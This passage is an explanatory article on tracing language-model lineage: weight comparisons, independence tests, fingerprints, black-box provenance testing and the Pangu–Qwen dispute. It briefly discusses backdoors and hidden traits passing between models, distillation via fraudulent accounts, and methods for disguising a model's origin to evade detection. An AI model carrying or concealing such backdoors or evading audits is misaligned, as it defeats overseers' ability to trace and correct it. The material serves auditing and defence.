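# Tracing Model Lineage and Data Provenance to Audit Inherited Traits

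## How one model shapes another, and what an auditor has to show

The lineage of an AI model is the set of earlier models that shaped it and the steps that connect them to it. Early large language models had hardly any lineage. Developers collected text from the web, trained a model on it, and tuned the result on examples from human annotators. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes how developers now use existing models to write training examples, to rewrite or discard web pages, and to score a new model's answers. Those existing models were built in much the same way, so the lineage usually extends further back than any one developer's records. Auditing lineage means finding out which earlier models shaped a model and whether it inherited anything from them, such as a bias or a concealed goal.

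Companies care about model lineage partly because of licences and intellectual property. It also matters for safety, because some dispositions rarely show in ordinary use. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so a tester who does not know the trigger may never see it. A tester who knows that a predecessor had a backdoor at least knows where to look. In April 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* that traits can also pass between models through training data with no visible connection to the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. Reading the data would not reveal such a trait. The researchers concluded that safety evaluations may need to examine "not just behavior, but the origins of models and training data", in a passage quoted in Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

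### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text cut into tokens (words or parts of words). The procedure returns a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the training text become more probable. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

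Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a checkpoint instead of random numbers, usually with a smaller and more specialised set of examples. The starting model is called the base model, and the result is called the derived model. Training can also use the model's own answers instead of ready-made text. In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores those answers, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

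Distillation is training a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Suppose the text so far is "My favourite animal is the", and the teacher's next-token probabilities are 0.5 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.2 for "owl". Logit distillation uses all three numbers to train the student. Sequence distillation uses only text that the teacher produced, which on this occasion might end in "dog". Write p(v) for the teacher's probability of token v, q(v) for the student's, and y for the token that actually stands in the teacher's text. Training then minimises one of two quantities at each position:

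- logit distillation: −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over all tokens v
- sequence distillation: −log q(y)

If the teacher's text comes from random draws, the second quantity averages out to the first, but it takes many draws for the student's training to reflect the owl's 0.2 accurately. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), a paper on machine translation, instead searches for a highly probable translation of each training sentence and trains the student on the output. Developers can also combine the teacher's text with the original text. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in translation, gives the word-by-word version as a weighted sum, with weight α on matching the teacher's probabilities and 1 − α on the original text.

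The two forms differ in who could have used them and in what evidence they leave for an auditor. Logit distillation requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which closed models generally do not provide. As *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a developer who distils a closed model therefore usually has only its text to work with. According to *KD4MT*, a developer can generate the teacher's text before training, so a file exists and somebody may have kept it, whereas the teacher's probabilities are typically computed during training and need never be saved to disk. In on-policy distillation, which *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) lists among the current methods, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, so an auditor who tried to identify the author of the training text would find the student.

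### What each route leaves behind

**Starting from another model's weights** leaves the most durable trace, because the trace is in the successor itself. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* that the path fine-tuning takes from the base model's weights is hard to replicate from a different starting point. Anyone with both sets of weights, which are public for openly published models, can subtract one from the other to see what fine-tuning changed. Further training, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and quantising (storing them with fewer digits) all weaken the trace.

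Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same shape, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights. If a weight is 0.8 in one parent and 0.2 in the other, it is 0.5 in the merged model. Both parents contribute to that value, but 0.6 and 0.4 also average to 0.5, so the auditor needs candidate parents to test against. Shang and colleagues include merging among the techniques someone might use to alter a stolen model.

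When a developer trains on another model's text, the evidence is in several places. The developer has the dataset, the successor may show the teacher's habits of wording, and if the teacher is a commercial service, its provider has the request logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) relies on the provider's logs. The company, which makes the Claude models, alleged that three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) had drawn over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators, in some cases with corroboration from industry partners. Anthropic is an interested party describing its competitors, and the logs are its own. Even taken at face value, they establish only that the exchanges took place. What the laboratories then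 did with the text has to be inferred, though the inference is a fairly natural one.

Filtering, rewriting and grading are harder to see. A filter determines which documents the successor trains on but adds no words to them. SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, trained on mathematical web pages selected by a classifier, which had been trained on quality ratings from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama does not appear in the SmolLM3 model card. Adhikesaven and colleagues found the link by following the documentation from one release to the next. A rewriting model leaves more of a trace because it supplies the wording, though the content comes from someone else. A grader contributes only scores. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, for example, judged answers during the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the training scripts show for which prompts.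 If the grader is a commercial service, its provider again holds logs, and Anthropic says that some of the DeepSeek traffic used Claude as a grader.

These less visible routes are also the more common ones. Adhikesaven and colleagues built ModSleuth, a system that reconstructs dependencies from public papers, model cards and code, and applied it to four well-documented releases. Of 1,654 verified links, 350 were operations on training data, such as generating, filtering and transforming it, and only 28 were links through weights. Another 463 shaped the developers' decisions, for example through evaluations, without being part of training. These are counts of documented relationships and don't measure influence, so one base model may well matter more than a hundred filters. They are also a lower bound, because they cover only what developers disclosed. The paper warns that many such dependencies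 "leave little or no trace in model parameters". This seems right, and it means that an auditor who could compare weights perfectly would still miss most of a modern model's lineage.

### Ancestry, influence and inheritance

In a hypothetical case, a developer downloads model A, whose weights are public, and fine-tunes it on 50,000 answers from a closed model, C, to make model B. B flatters its users and praises plainly bad business plans. C also does this, but A does not.

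A and C are both ancestors of B because A's weights and C's text went into making it. C influenced B if B would behave differently had the developer left C out. A model can be an ancestor of B without influencing it. For example, if A already wrote much the same answers as C, the 50,000 examples may have changed very little.

Now suppose that C did influence B, and that B lays out its answers in C's distinctive way, which A never did. The flattery could still have another source. Perhaps the 50,000 questions came mostly from people looking for encouragement, and any courteous set of answers would have pushed A in the same direction. Inheritance is the claim that B flatters *because* C does, and the way to test it is a control student, a model that goes through the same training without the suspected teacher. Here the auditor would fine-tune A on answers to the same questions from a model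 D that does not flatter. If the control flatters as well, the case against C more or less collapses. If it does not, and the difference holds over several training runs, the case is strong. (The implication does run in the other direction. If B got its flattery from C, then C influenced B and is in its lineage.)

A teacher model may influence a student without passing on all of its properties. For example, Anthropic worries about distilled models because it thinks they are unlikely to retain Claude's safeguards even as they gain its capabilities. This is a prediction rather than a measured result.

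A real case shows how much evidence is needed to establish that a recurring trait was inherited. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Later, with GPT-5.4, the company found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage that personality scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. During training, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with these words.

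OpenAI plausibly explains this as a loop in which answers from reward training end up as fine-tuning data. However, GPT-5.5 began training before the company had found the cause, so the same reward may have acted on it afresh. In that case, the two generations share a cause and the later one inherited nothing. Training a copy of GPT-5.5 without the creature examples could have distinguished between the two explanations. OpenAI doesn't mention doing this, although as the developer it had access to every reward signal and dataset.

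### What the auditor can see

Outside auditors have less information. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) classify these auditors' positions by the information available to them.

Weight access, or white-box access, lets the auditor read the parameters, watch the internal computation and fine-tune the model. It is well suited to testing whether one model's weights derive from another's, provided the auditor also has the suspected predecessor's weights. In the invented case, this settles A but leaves C open.

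An auditor with query access, also called black-box access, can only send prompts and read answers. Some services also return token probabilities, which Casper and colleagues class as one form of grey-box access. Queries can show that a trait is present, but Casper and colleagues judge them unreliable for finding backdoors, since auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers sometimes swap in a quantised or weaker model under heavy load without notice, or update the model during an evaluation. Answers collected on different days may therefore come from different models.

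Records include training data, source code, logs and documentation, and access to them is often the only way to learn that a filter or grader was used. Some records are public. Access to the rest depends on the developer, and Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data.

An auditor with access to the developer can question staff, request a reference checkpoint (an earlier version of the same model, for comparison) and have the company train a control student. An auditor could best test inheritance with this access, but it is very rare. Brundage and colleagues knew of only one staff interview in any outside assessment of a leading model. Such access also makes the auditor depend on the company's honesty. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how far the auditor must take the company's word, and they consider the grade that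 would rule out serious deception not yet feasible.

### How often a test is wrong

Most tests of lineage compare a score with a cut-off. Shang and colleagues, for example, compute the similarity between two models and assign them to one family if it reaches a threshold T. Raising T produces fewer false positives, where an unrelated pair passes, but more false negatives, where a related pair fails. Someone who has stolen a model will try to cause a false negative, while someone who falsely claims that a successful model was derived from theirs will try to cause a false positive.

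A p-value is the probability of getting a score at least as high as the one observed if the suspicion were wrong. Suppose an auditor scores B and 99 models unrelated to A against A in the same way, and B scores higher than all 99. If B were also unrelated to A, each of the 100 models would be equally likely to score highest, so the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01.

The probability that B descends from A depends on how likely descent was before the test as well as on the p-value, so a p-value of 0.01 does not make descent 99% likely. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 models from a public repository, of which 10 descend from A, and flags every model with a p-value of 0.01 or less. If the test has a false negative rate of 10%, it catches 9 of the 10. It also flags about 1% of the 990 unrelated models, or roughly 10, so slightly more than half of the 19 flagged models are unrelated to A. With the same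 p-value, descent is much more likely if the auditor had a good reason to suspect B before running the test.

The choice of the 99 comparison models also matters. Shang and colleagues note that models from separate lineages can hold similar knowledge because their training data overlap. If A and B trained on much of the same text and the 99 did not, B may come first for that reason alone.

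## Comparing weights to test for a common ancestor

Overlapping training data is less of a problem when an auditor compares weights instead of behaviour. Two models that learned from the same text may give similar answers, but their weights have almost nothing in common unless they started from the same initial weights.

A network's weights are random before training. Training shapes its hidden units, which are the intermediate values each layer computes, but the random starting weights largely determine which unit ends up with which role. Many arrangements of roles work about equally well, so two runs with different starting weights settle on different arrangements.

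The usual measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and close to 0 for two unrelated lists. For unrelated lists of n numbers, its typical size is about 1/√n. That is under 0.02 for 4,096 numbers and even smaller for the millions in a whole layer.

Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights and changes them only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, report a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between Llama-2-7B and its community fine-tune Nous-Hermes. A copy of Mistral-7B quantised to roughly four bits per weight scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

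### The same model in different numbers

The difficulty is that one model can exist in many versions whose numbers look nothing alike. Llama and similar models consist of a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. For an input x, the MLP computes

Σᵢ dᵢ · σ(gᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x)

The sum runs over the hidden units. Unit i has "gate" weights gᵢ, "up" weights uᵢ and "down" weights dᵢ, and σ is a fixed function. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so shuffling the units leaves the model's outputs unchanged. So does doubling uᵢ and halving dᵢ.

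Suppose a tiny MLP has two units with up weights (3, 0) and (0, 3), or (3, 0, 0, 3) as one list. Swapping the units changes the list to (0, 3, 3, 0). Both networks compute the same function, but the cosine between their lists is 0, as if the models were unrelated.

Simple comparisons can also fail when nobody has altered anything. Earlier work by Xu and colleagues found that the plain distance between two sets of weights is sometimes larger for related models than for unrelated ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with comparing outputs. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its next-token probabilities differ more from Llama 2's than those of the original Llama do, even though the original Llama was trained separately.

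### An exact test of independence

Zhu and colleagues turn the shuffling problem into a test. Their null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, which is true if the models started from separate random weights. They treat everything else about training as fixed, so two models with separate starting weights count as independent even if they share all their training data or one was distilled from the other's outputs.

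Before training, every ordering of the hidden units is equally likely, and standard training methods treat all units alike. Had the units started in a different order, training would have produced the same model in that order. A shuffled copy of model 1 is therefore a model that the training run could just as easily have produced, and an auditor can make as many of these as needed without training anything. The procedure is:

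1. Compute a similarity score between model 1 and model 2.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of model 1 at random and compute the score again. Do this T times.
3. Rank the original score among all T + 1 scores. If it is the highest, the p-value is 1/(T + 1).

If model 2 is independent of model 1, the original ordering is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled ones. With 99 shuffles, an unrelated pair therefore has exactly a 1 in 100 chance of getting a p-value of 0.01. The p-value is exact without a well-chosen set of comparison models or any assumption about how model 2 was made. A developer who knows how model 1 was trained can therefore rely on it without trusting whoever published model 2.

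Very small p-values would take a prohibitive number of shuffles, so the researchers also built a score whose distribution they could work out in advance. It pairs each unit of model 1 with one unit of model 2, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. In related models, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In independent models the pairing is a random shuffle. If unit i pairs with unit π(i) and there are h units, the rank correlation is

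r = 1 − 6 Σ (i − π(i))² / (h(h² − 1))

This correlation is 1 for perfect order and around 0 for a random one. Each block of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units, so even a correlation of 0.1 gives a p-value of about 10⁻³³. Since the units of each block can be shuffled separately, the blocks provide independent p-values. The researchers combine these with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms.

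They tried the tests on 21 models that share the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture and have a publicly documented history. Of the 210 pairs, 69 had a common ancestor and 141 did not. With the pairing score, every related pair had a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest value the software could record. The p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model trained from Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2-70B. Llama 3.1-70B tested as independent of Llama 2-70B, with a p-value of 0.571.

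To check whether shared data could create a false match, the team trained two OLMo-architecture models on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They ran the exact test with several different scores at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, and got p-values between 0.06 and 0.93. The training run was short, but this is the right control, and it shows no sign that shared data creates a false match.

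The exact test relies on the order of the units, however, so someone can easily evade it by shuffling them after fine-tuning. It also works only for two models with the same architecture. For other cases, Zhu and colleagues run text through both models and pair the units of one with the units of the other twice, first by the values that the gate weights produce and then by the values that the up weights produce. A shuffle that preserves the model's answers presumably has to move a unit's gate and up weights together, so in related models the two pairings agree whatever order the units are in.

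This robust version lacks the guarantee, because no theorem rules out agreement between the pairings of unrelated models. In practice, its score behaved like a p-value on the 141 unrelated pairs and was below the recordable minimum on all 69 related ones. On the two OLMo-type models, the score fell steadily during training, from 0.809 to 0.027. This is less worrying because the 141 pairs of finished models showed no similar drift towards 0.

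The robust version can also show which parts of a model came from elsewhere. Meta had reported that it pruned Llama 3.2-3B from Llama 3.1-8B. The test matched all 28 blocks of the smaller model to blocks of the larger one. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match, so Meta presumably removed them. Neither version of the test shows whether one model is the other's parent or both descend from a third.

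### Fingerprints and their error rates

Other methods compute a similarity score without a p-value, and the auditor has to find a cut-off by trying pairs whose history is known.

HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, multiplies weight matrices together so that reordering cancels out. One of its products is E·W_Qᵀ·W_K·Eᵀ. Here E is the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a list of numbers, W_Q and W_K are two of the attention matrices, and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. If someone reorders the coordinates with a permutation matrix P, then E becomes EP, W_Q becomes W_Q·P and W_K becomes W_K·P. Since P·Pᵀ is the identity matrix, P disappears from the product.

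In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) computed HuRef scores for 20 pairs of models with a shared base model and 27 unrelated pairs. All the related pairs scored at least 0.996. Most unrelated pairs scored near 0, and the highest, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, scored 0.385. Any cut-off between 0.385 and 0.996 therefore classifies all 47 pairs correctly. HuRef cannot compare models with different numbers of layers.

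*REEF* (2024) compares internal representations instead of weights. The auditor gives both models the same inputs and measures how similar their internal values are. According to *ImF* (2025), a paper on fingerprints that developers plant in their models, REEF withstands repeated fine-tuning, pruning, merging and permutation. Bin Adil and Aamir rate its published robustness as the strongest of any method, though it requires running both models on graphics processors. Overlapping training data is probably a bigger concern for REEF than for weight comparisons, since internal representations reflect what a model has learned as well as where it started.

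Spectral methods use the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. Shuffling or rotating the coordinates doesn't change the singular values. Chen and colleagues reduce them to one number per layer, the square root of the sum of their squares. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so it is quick to compute. For each kind of matrix, these numbers form a curve from the first layer to the last. The "Trace" score is the correlation between two models' curves, averaged over seven kinds of matrix.

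Trace never fell below 0.997 on the 20 pairs with a shared base. The researchers also wanted to recognise models of the same series but different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Ten such pairs scored between 0.451 and 0.930, and the 27 unrelated pairs scored between 0.032 and 0.622. A randomly chosen same-series pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair 85% of the time.

It isn't clear how much an auditor should infer from this. Models of different sizes normally start from separate random weights, so a middling score suggests a shared recipe more than a shared ancestor. Such a score can also drop sharply when the weights change slightly. When the researchers added a little random noise, at a level chosen to preserve how the models work, the score for Gemma-2B against Gemma-7B dropped from 0.617 to 0.029, and the score for Mistral-7B against Mixtral dropped from 0.868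 to 0.426. The scores of pairs with a shared base hardly changed.

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, an open-source tool, works in two stages. The first compares configuration files, which list things like the number of layers, and can classify a pair as related if they match exactly. This seems risky as a basis for accusing anyone. Cisco itself points out that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks, and that a configuration file cannot show whether anyone copied the weights. When the configuration is ambiguous, the second stage combines five signals from the weights:

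- the geometric relationships between the embeddings of different tokens
- the distribution of the embeddings' lengths
- the normalisation layers, small sets of weights that rescale values between the larger layers and change little in fine-tuning
- the way the overall size of the weights varies with depth
- the direct cosine similarity of sampled weights

The kit ignores similarity between tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens, when it computes this score, because models with unrelated weights, such as StableLM and Pythia, can have the same tokenizer. On 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, with a cut-off of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, the kit made four errors. From Cisco's description, all four seem to be related pairs that it missed after drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into 4 layers or rebuilding the vocabulary, which would mean there were no false positives.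 Cisco's benchmark evidently counts some distilled models as related, whereas Zhu and colleagues would count them only if they also inherited weights.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, estimates the probability that one model descends from another, using four kinds of signal (depth curves, normalisation weights, direct cosines and singular values). It reports a match at 0.90 or above and treats scores between 0.50 and 0.90 as unresolved. It samples the same positions in every model, so it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of about 15 gigabytes. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 derived models whose publishers, or the parent's publishers, had documented the parentage. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates for all of them, and none of 107 unrelated pairs scored above 0.66.

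| Method | Related pairs tested | Missed | Unrelated pairs tested | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test (Zhu and colleagues) | 69 | 0 | 141 | at whatever rate the auditor sets |
| HuRef (measured by Chen and colleagues) | 20 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Trace (Chen and colleagues) | 20 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| modelDNA (Bin Adil and Aamir) | 13 | 0 | 107 | 0 |
| Model Provenance Kit (Cisco) | 55 | 4 | 56 | 0 |

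The zeros for HuRef and Trace are based on a cut-off chosen after seeing the scores, which makes both methods look somewhat better than they are. The 37 unrelated pairs for Trace include the ten same-series pairs.

### Heavy retraining and deliberate disguise

In most of these pairs, nobody was trying to hide the model's origin. Zhu and colleagues simulated an attempt to do so with Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2. They rotated the coordinates in which its layers exchange information and replaced its normalisation weights, compensating elsewhere so that every output stayed the same. Its HuRef scores against Llama 2 fell from at least 0.988 to at most 0.155, close to the 0.129 that an unrelated model reached. The exact test also failed to detect the relationship, with a p-value of 0.688, but the robust version still gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. The team also tried to calculate the rotation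 and undo it, but the same calculation aligned unrelated models too, so alignment was not evidence of a common ancestor.

In a second experiment, they replaced one MLP of Vicuna at a time with a new one, twice as wide, and trained it from random weights to imitate the old one on random inputs. The robust test still detected the link in all 32 layers. The largest p-value was about 10⁻²⁶, from the one layer where the imitation was poor. All the others were below 10⁻¹⁷⁰. Apparently, a layer that imitates another closely enough recovers much the same hidden units, even when it is trained from random weights. The experiment did not test replacing every layer at once.

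Changes in depth can defeat some tools even when developers don't intend to deceive anyone. For example, modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, a 48-layer model built from a 32-layer one. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, shuffling or rotation also defeats three of the tool's four signals, leaving only the singular values. They cite Nasery and colleagues (2025), whose attacks defeated several fingerprints that researchers had believed robust. Chen and colleagues report that Trace still detects a shared base after quantisation, pruning and merging, though none of these is designed to evade detection.

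### Taking a merge apart

A merged model has several parents, and an auditor may want to know how much each contributed. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate this by relying on how the common merging methods work: they compute each new weight as a weighted average of the parents' weights, or something very close to one. If y is the merged model's weights at the sampled positions and x₀, x₁, x₂ are those of the candidate parents, then y is approximately α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, and the α's are the contributions to solve for.

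An ordinary least-squares fit fails, because the parents are usually fine-tunes of one base model and their weights are nearly identical, with cosines of 0.99 or more. Requiring the α's to add up to 1 solves the problem. It allows the auditor to subtract the base model x₀ from everything:

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀)

Each bracket now contains only what one parent's fine-tuning changed, and separate fine-tuning runs tend to change the weights in unrelated directions. Suppose the base model's weights are 0.50 at two positions. Parent 1 changed only the first, to 0.54, and parent 2 changed only the second, to 0.46. If the merged model has 0.52 and 0.48, it contains half of each parent's change. A real fit estimates these shares in the same way, using about half a million positions.

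The fit was tested on merges with published recipes. NeuralPipe-7B mixes two Mistral fine-tunes in proportions that vary by layer, and the recovered proportions for the attention matrices correlated at 0.999 with those in the recipe. Monarch-7B mixes three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

Even so, the tool labelled Monarch "ambiguous". It labels a model a merge only if a mixture of parents removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. Monarch reached only 22%, and an unmerged fine-tune of the same base can reach about 25% by chance. Two of Monarch's parents also differed from the base in such similar ways that each one's share of the mixture was hard to estimate.

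The result of the fit depends heavily on which candidates are listed. When the list included Monarch, an ancestor of AlphaMonarch-7B, the fit correctly gave Monarch a weight of 1.000. When the list included more distant ancestors but not Monarch, the fit split the weight among them, with 0.44 going to one. An auditor who didn't know about Monarch could easily mistake those weights for the proportions in which the listed models were combined to make AlphaMonarch.

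### Which model came first

A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two models is the parent. Release dates help, but a company can publish an old model late. As Bin Adil and Aamir describe it, *On the Origin of Llamas* (2024), by Horwitz and colleagues, reconstructs directed family trees for whole populations of models, using assumptions about what such trees look like and the distances between the models' weights. Undocumented merges remained an open problem for this approach, as one would expect, since a merged model has more than one parent and each model in a tree has only one.

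Shang and colleagues, who work on classifiers and image generators as well as language models, test a specific claim that P is the parent of C. Their method uses the weights of both models and also θ₀, the parent's weights before it was trained. From these they construct a third model with weights

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

If a weight started at 0.1 and is 0.5 in the parent and 0.6 in the child, it is 0.0 in the third model. This model is meant to encode whatever part of the parent's knowledge fine-tuning changed or erased. The test gives all three models the same probe inputs, converts their responses into vectors, and checks whether the parent's vector equals the sum of the other two. Swapping the roles of parent and child produces a different third model, so the check depends on which model is treated as the parent.

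Under their theorem, this consistency is necessary but not sufficient for descent, so failing the check is stronger evidence against a claimed parent than passing it is evidence for one. The check also requires θ₀, which many developers may not have kept. The researchers assume that a hosting platform stores it and that claimants can't alter it. This assumption matters for one of the frauds they want to catch, in which someone copies a model's grandparent and presents the copy as the parent to take credit for the result.

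### Searching a hub of two million models

Bin Adil and Aamir cite Horwitz and colleagues' finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, have no documented parentage. A scan of the whole repository would have to cover over 2 million models by Cisco's count, or 2.9 million by Bin Adil and Aamir's count in July 2026.

Suppose an auditor compares 2 million models with model A, and nearly all of them are unrelated to it. A false positive rate of 1%, which meant about 10 false matches in the earlier example of 1,000 models, would mean about 20,000 here. To keep the chance of even one false match in the whole scan at 5%, the auditor has to divide 5% by the number of comparisons:

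0.05 / 2,000,000 = 0.000000025

Each comparison would then need a p-value of 2.5 in 100 million or less.

Plain shuffling would take about 40 million shuffles per comparison to reach a small enough p-value. The pairing version of the exact test reaches far smaller values immediately, provided the two models have the same architecture and the assumptions about training hold. Similarity scores are less suited to this many comparisons because their false positive rate has to be estimated from trials on unrelated pairs. With zero errors in 107 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.8% at the usual 95% confidence level, or some 55,000 false matches in 2 million comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge this limit, saying that their perfect result means "no errors at this scale". A score that takes little compute is still useful for listing possibly related models, as long as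 a stricter test follows.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Later papers cite the analysis under the names of Do-hyeon Yoon and five co-authors. The group measured how widely the attention weights in each layer spread around their average, and plotted this spread across the layers of each model. The two models' curves had a correlation of 0.927. The analysis put unrelated models at roughly 0.3 to 0.7 and derived ones above 0.9. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, Huawei denied the derivation, the online repository with the analysis came down, and the argument continued in the international press with no neutral party able to rerun the numbers.

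Later results from Chen and colleagues weaken the accusation considerably. They applied the same method to their 27 unrelated pairs, and 15 pairs scored above 0.7. Five, or almost one in five, scored above the 0.927 correlation between Pangu and Qwen, including Llama-3.1-8B against Mistral-7B (0.952) and Llama-2-7B against DeepSeek-LLM-7B (0.956). This may be partly because each curve has only a few dozen points, and if the spread of the weights tends to rise or fall with depth in most models, their curves will correlate whether or not the models are related.

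The one-in-five figure is only a rough guide, because Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method and their models are mostly smaller than the two in dispute. It does not clear Huawei either. All 20 of their pairs with a shared base scored 0.997 or higher by the HonestAGI method, but those were ordinary fine-tunes, and a model that had been rebuilt and trained much further could well score lower. A correlation of 0.927 is therefore weak evidence either way. The robust test of Zhu and colleagues, which compares thousands of hidden units per layer and works even when architectures differ, would have been a better way to settle the matter.

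## Testing ancestry when only a model's answers can be seen

In the Pangu dispute, Huawei and Alibaba had both published their models' weights. But when a company offers a model only as an online service, an outside auditor has to work from the model's answers.

Because fine-tuning changes a model's weights so little, it usually changes the answers only slightly. A model fine-tuned to summarise contracts, for example, will still produce the same next word as its base model for most unfinished sentences about other subjects. Unrelated models often agree as well, so the auditor has to show that the suspect model agrees with its presumed parent more than unrelated models do.

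### Counting agreements

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a test that needs only text:

1. Collect unfinished sentences whose next word is hard to guess, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". ("To be or not to" would be useless, since nearly every model continues it in the same way.)
2. Send them to the suspect, the presumed parent and a set of control models that are clearly not ancestors of the suspect. Record the first token of each answer.
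3. Calculate how often the suspect agrees with the parent and how often it agrees with each control.
4. For each control, test whether the parent's lead is larger than the random choice of prompts would explain. The suspect counts as derived only if the parent beats every control.

Step 4 is a standard z-test. If the suspect agrees with the parent on a share μ of T prompts and with a control on a share μᵢ, and m is the average of the two shares, then

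z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m)/T)

Suppose the suspect agrees with the parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with three controls on 450, 480 and 510. The closest control gives z = 0.11/0.022, or about 5, and a p-value of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. To allow for the three comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. All three are well below these thresholds.

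If a fourth control agrees with the suspect on 600 prompts, the candidate parent's lead over it has a z of only 0.9 and a p-value of 0.18, so the test no longer identifies a parent. With 10,000 prompts and the same agreement rates, z rises to 2.9, the p-value falls to 0.002, and the candidate passes again. But a lead of two percentage points could easily come from similar training data instead of descent.

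The published results show the same problem. Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face in two groups, one with 1 to 4 billion parameters and one with under 1 billion. The test had to pick each model's parent from all the pre-trained models in its group, 10 for the larger models and 57 for the smaller ones. These pre-trained models also served as the controls. Precision is the share of the test's positive findings that are correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent it finds.

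| Prompts per model | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

More prompts raise recall but lower precision, because the test also picks up weak similarities unrelated to descent. Recall is also limited because the test can only identify the model that agrees most with the suspect. With 3,000 prompts, that model was the true parent in 93% of cases in the first group and 89% in the second.

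Auditors can use fewer prompts if they choose them well. For each prompt they needed, the researchers drew 64 candidates and kept the one that best separated the pre-trained models. This cut the number of prompts from 3,000 to 500 with no loss of accuracy, but the statistical guarantee does not hold for prompts chosen this way.

The choice of controls matters much more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The second group included specialised models, such as those for medicine and programming. Programming models tend to agree with each other, so if the controls are all general-purpose, an unrelated programming model can look like the parent of the one being tested. In a real case, the auditor can choose controls from the same field.

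When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, precision rose to nearly 100%. This somewhat overstates the precision to expect in practice, because the researchers chose the false parents at random, whereas a real accuser would name a model that already looked similar. The precision figures also depend on how many of the tested models have a parent in the pool. In the second group, 383 of 531 did. The proportion would be far lower on a public hub, so the base-rate problem would arise again there.

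### Independent models that agree more than relatives

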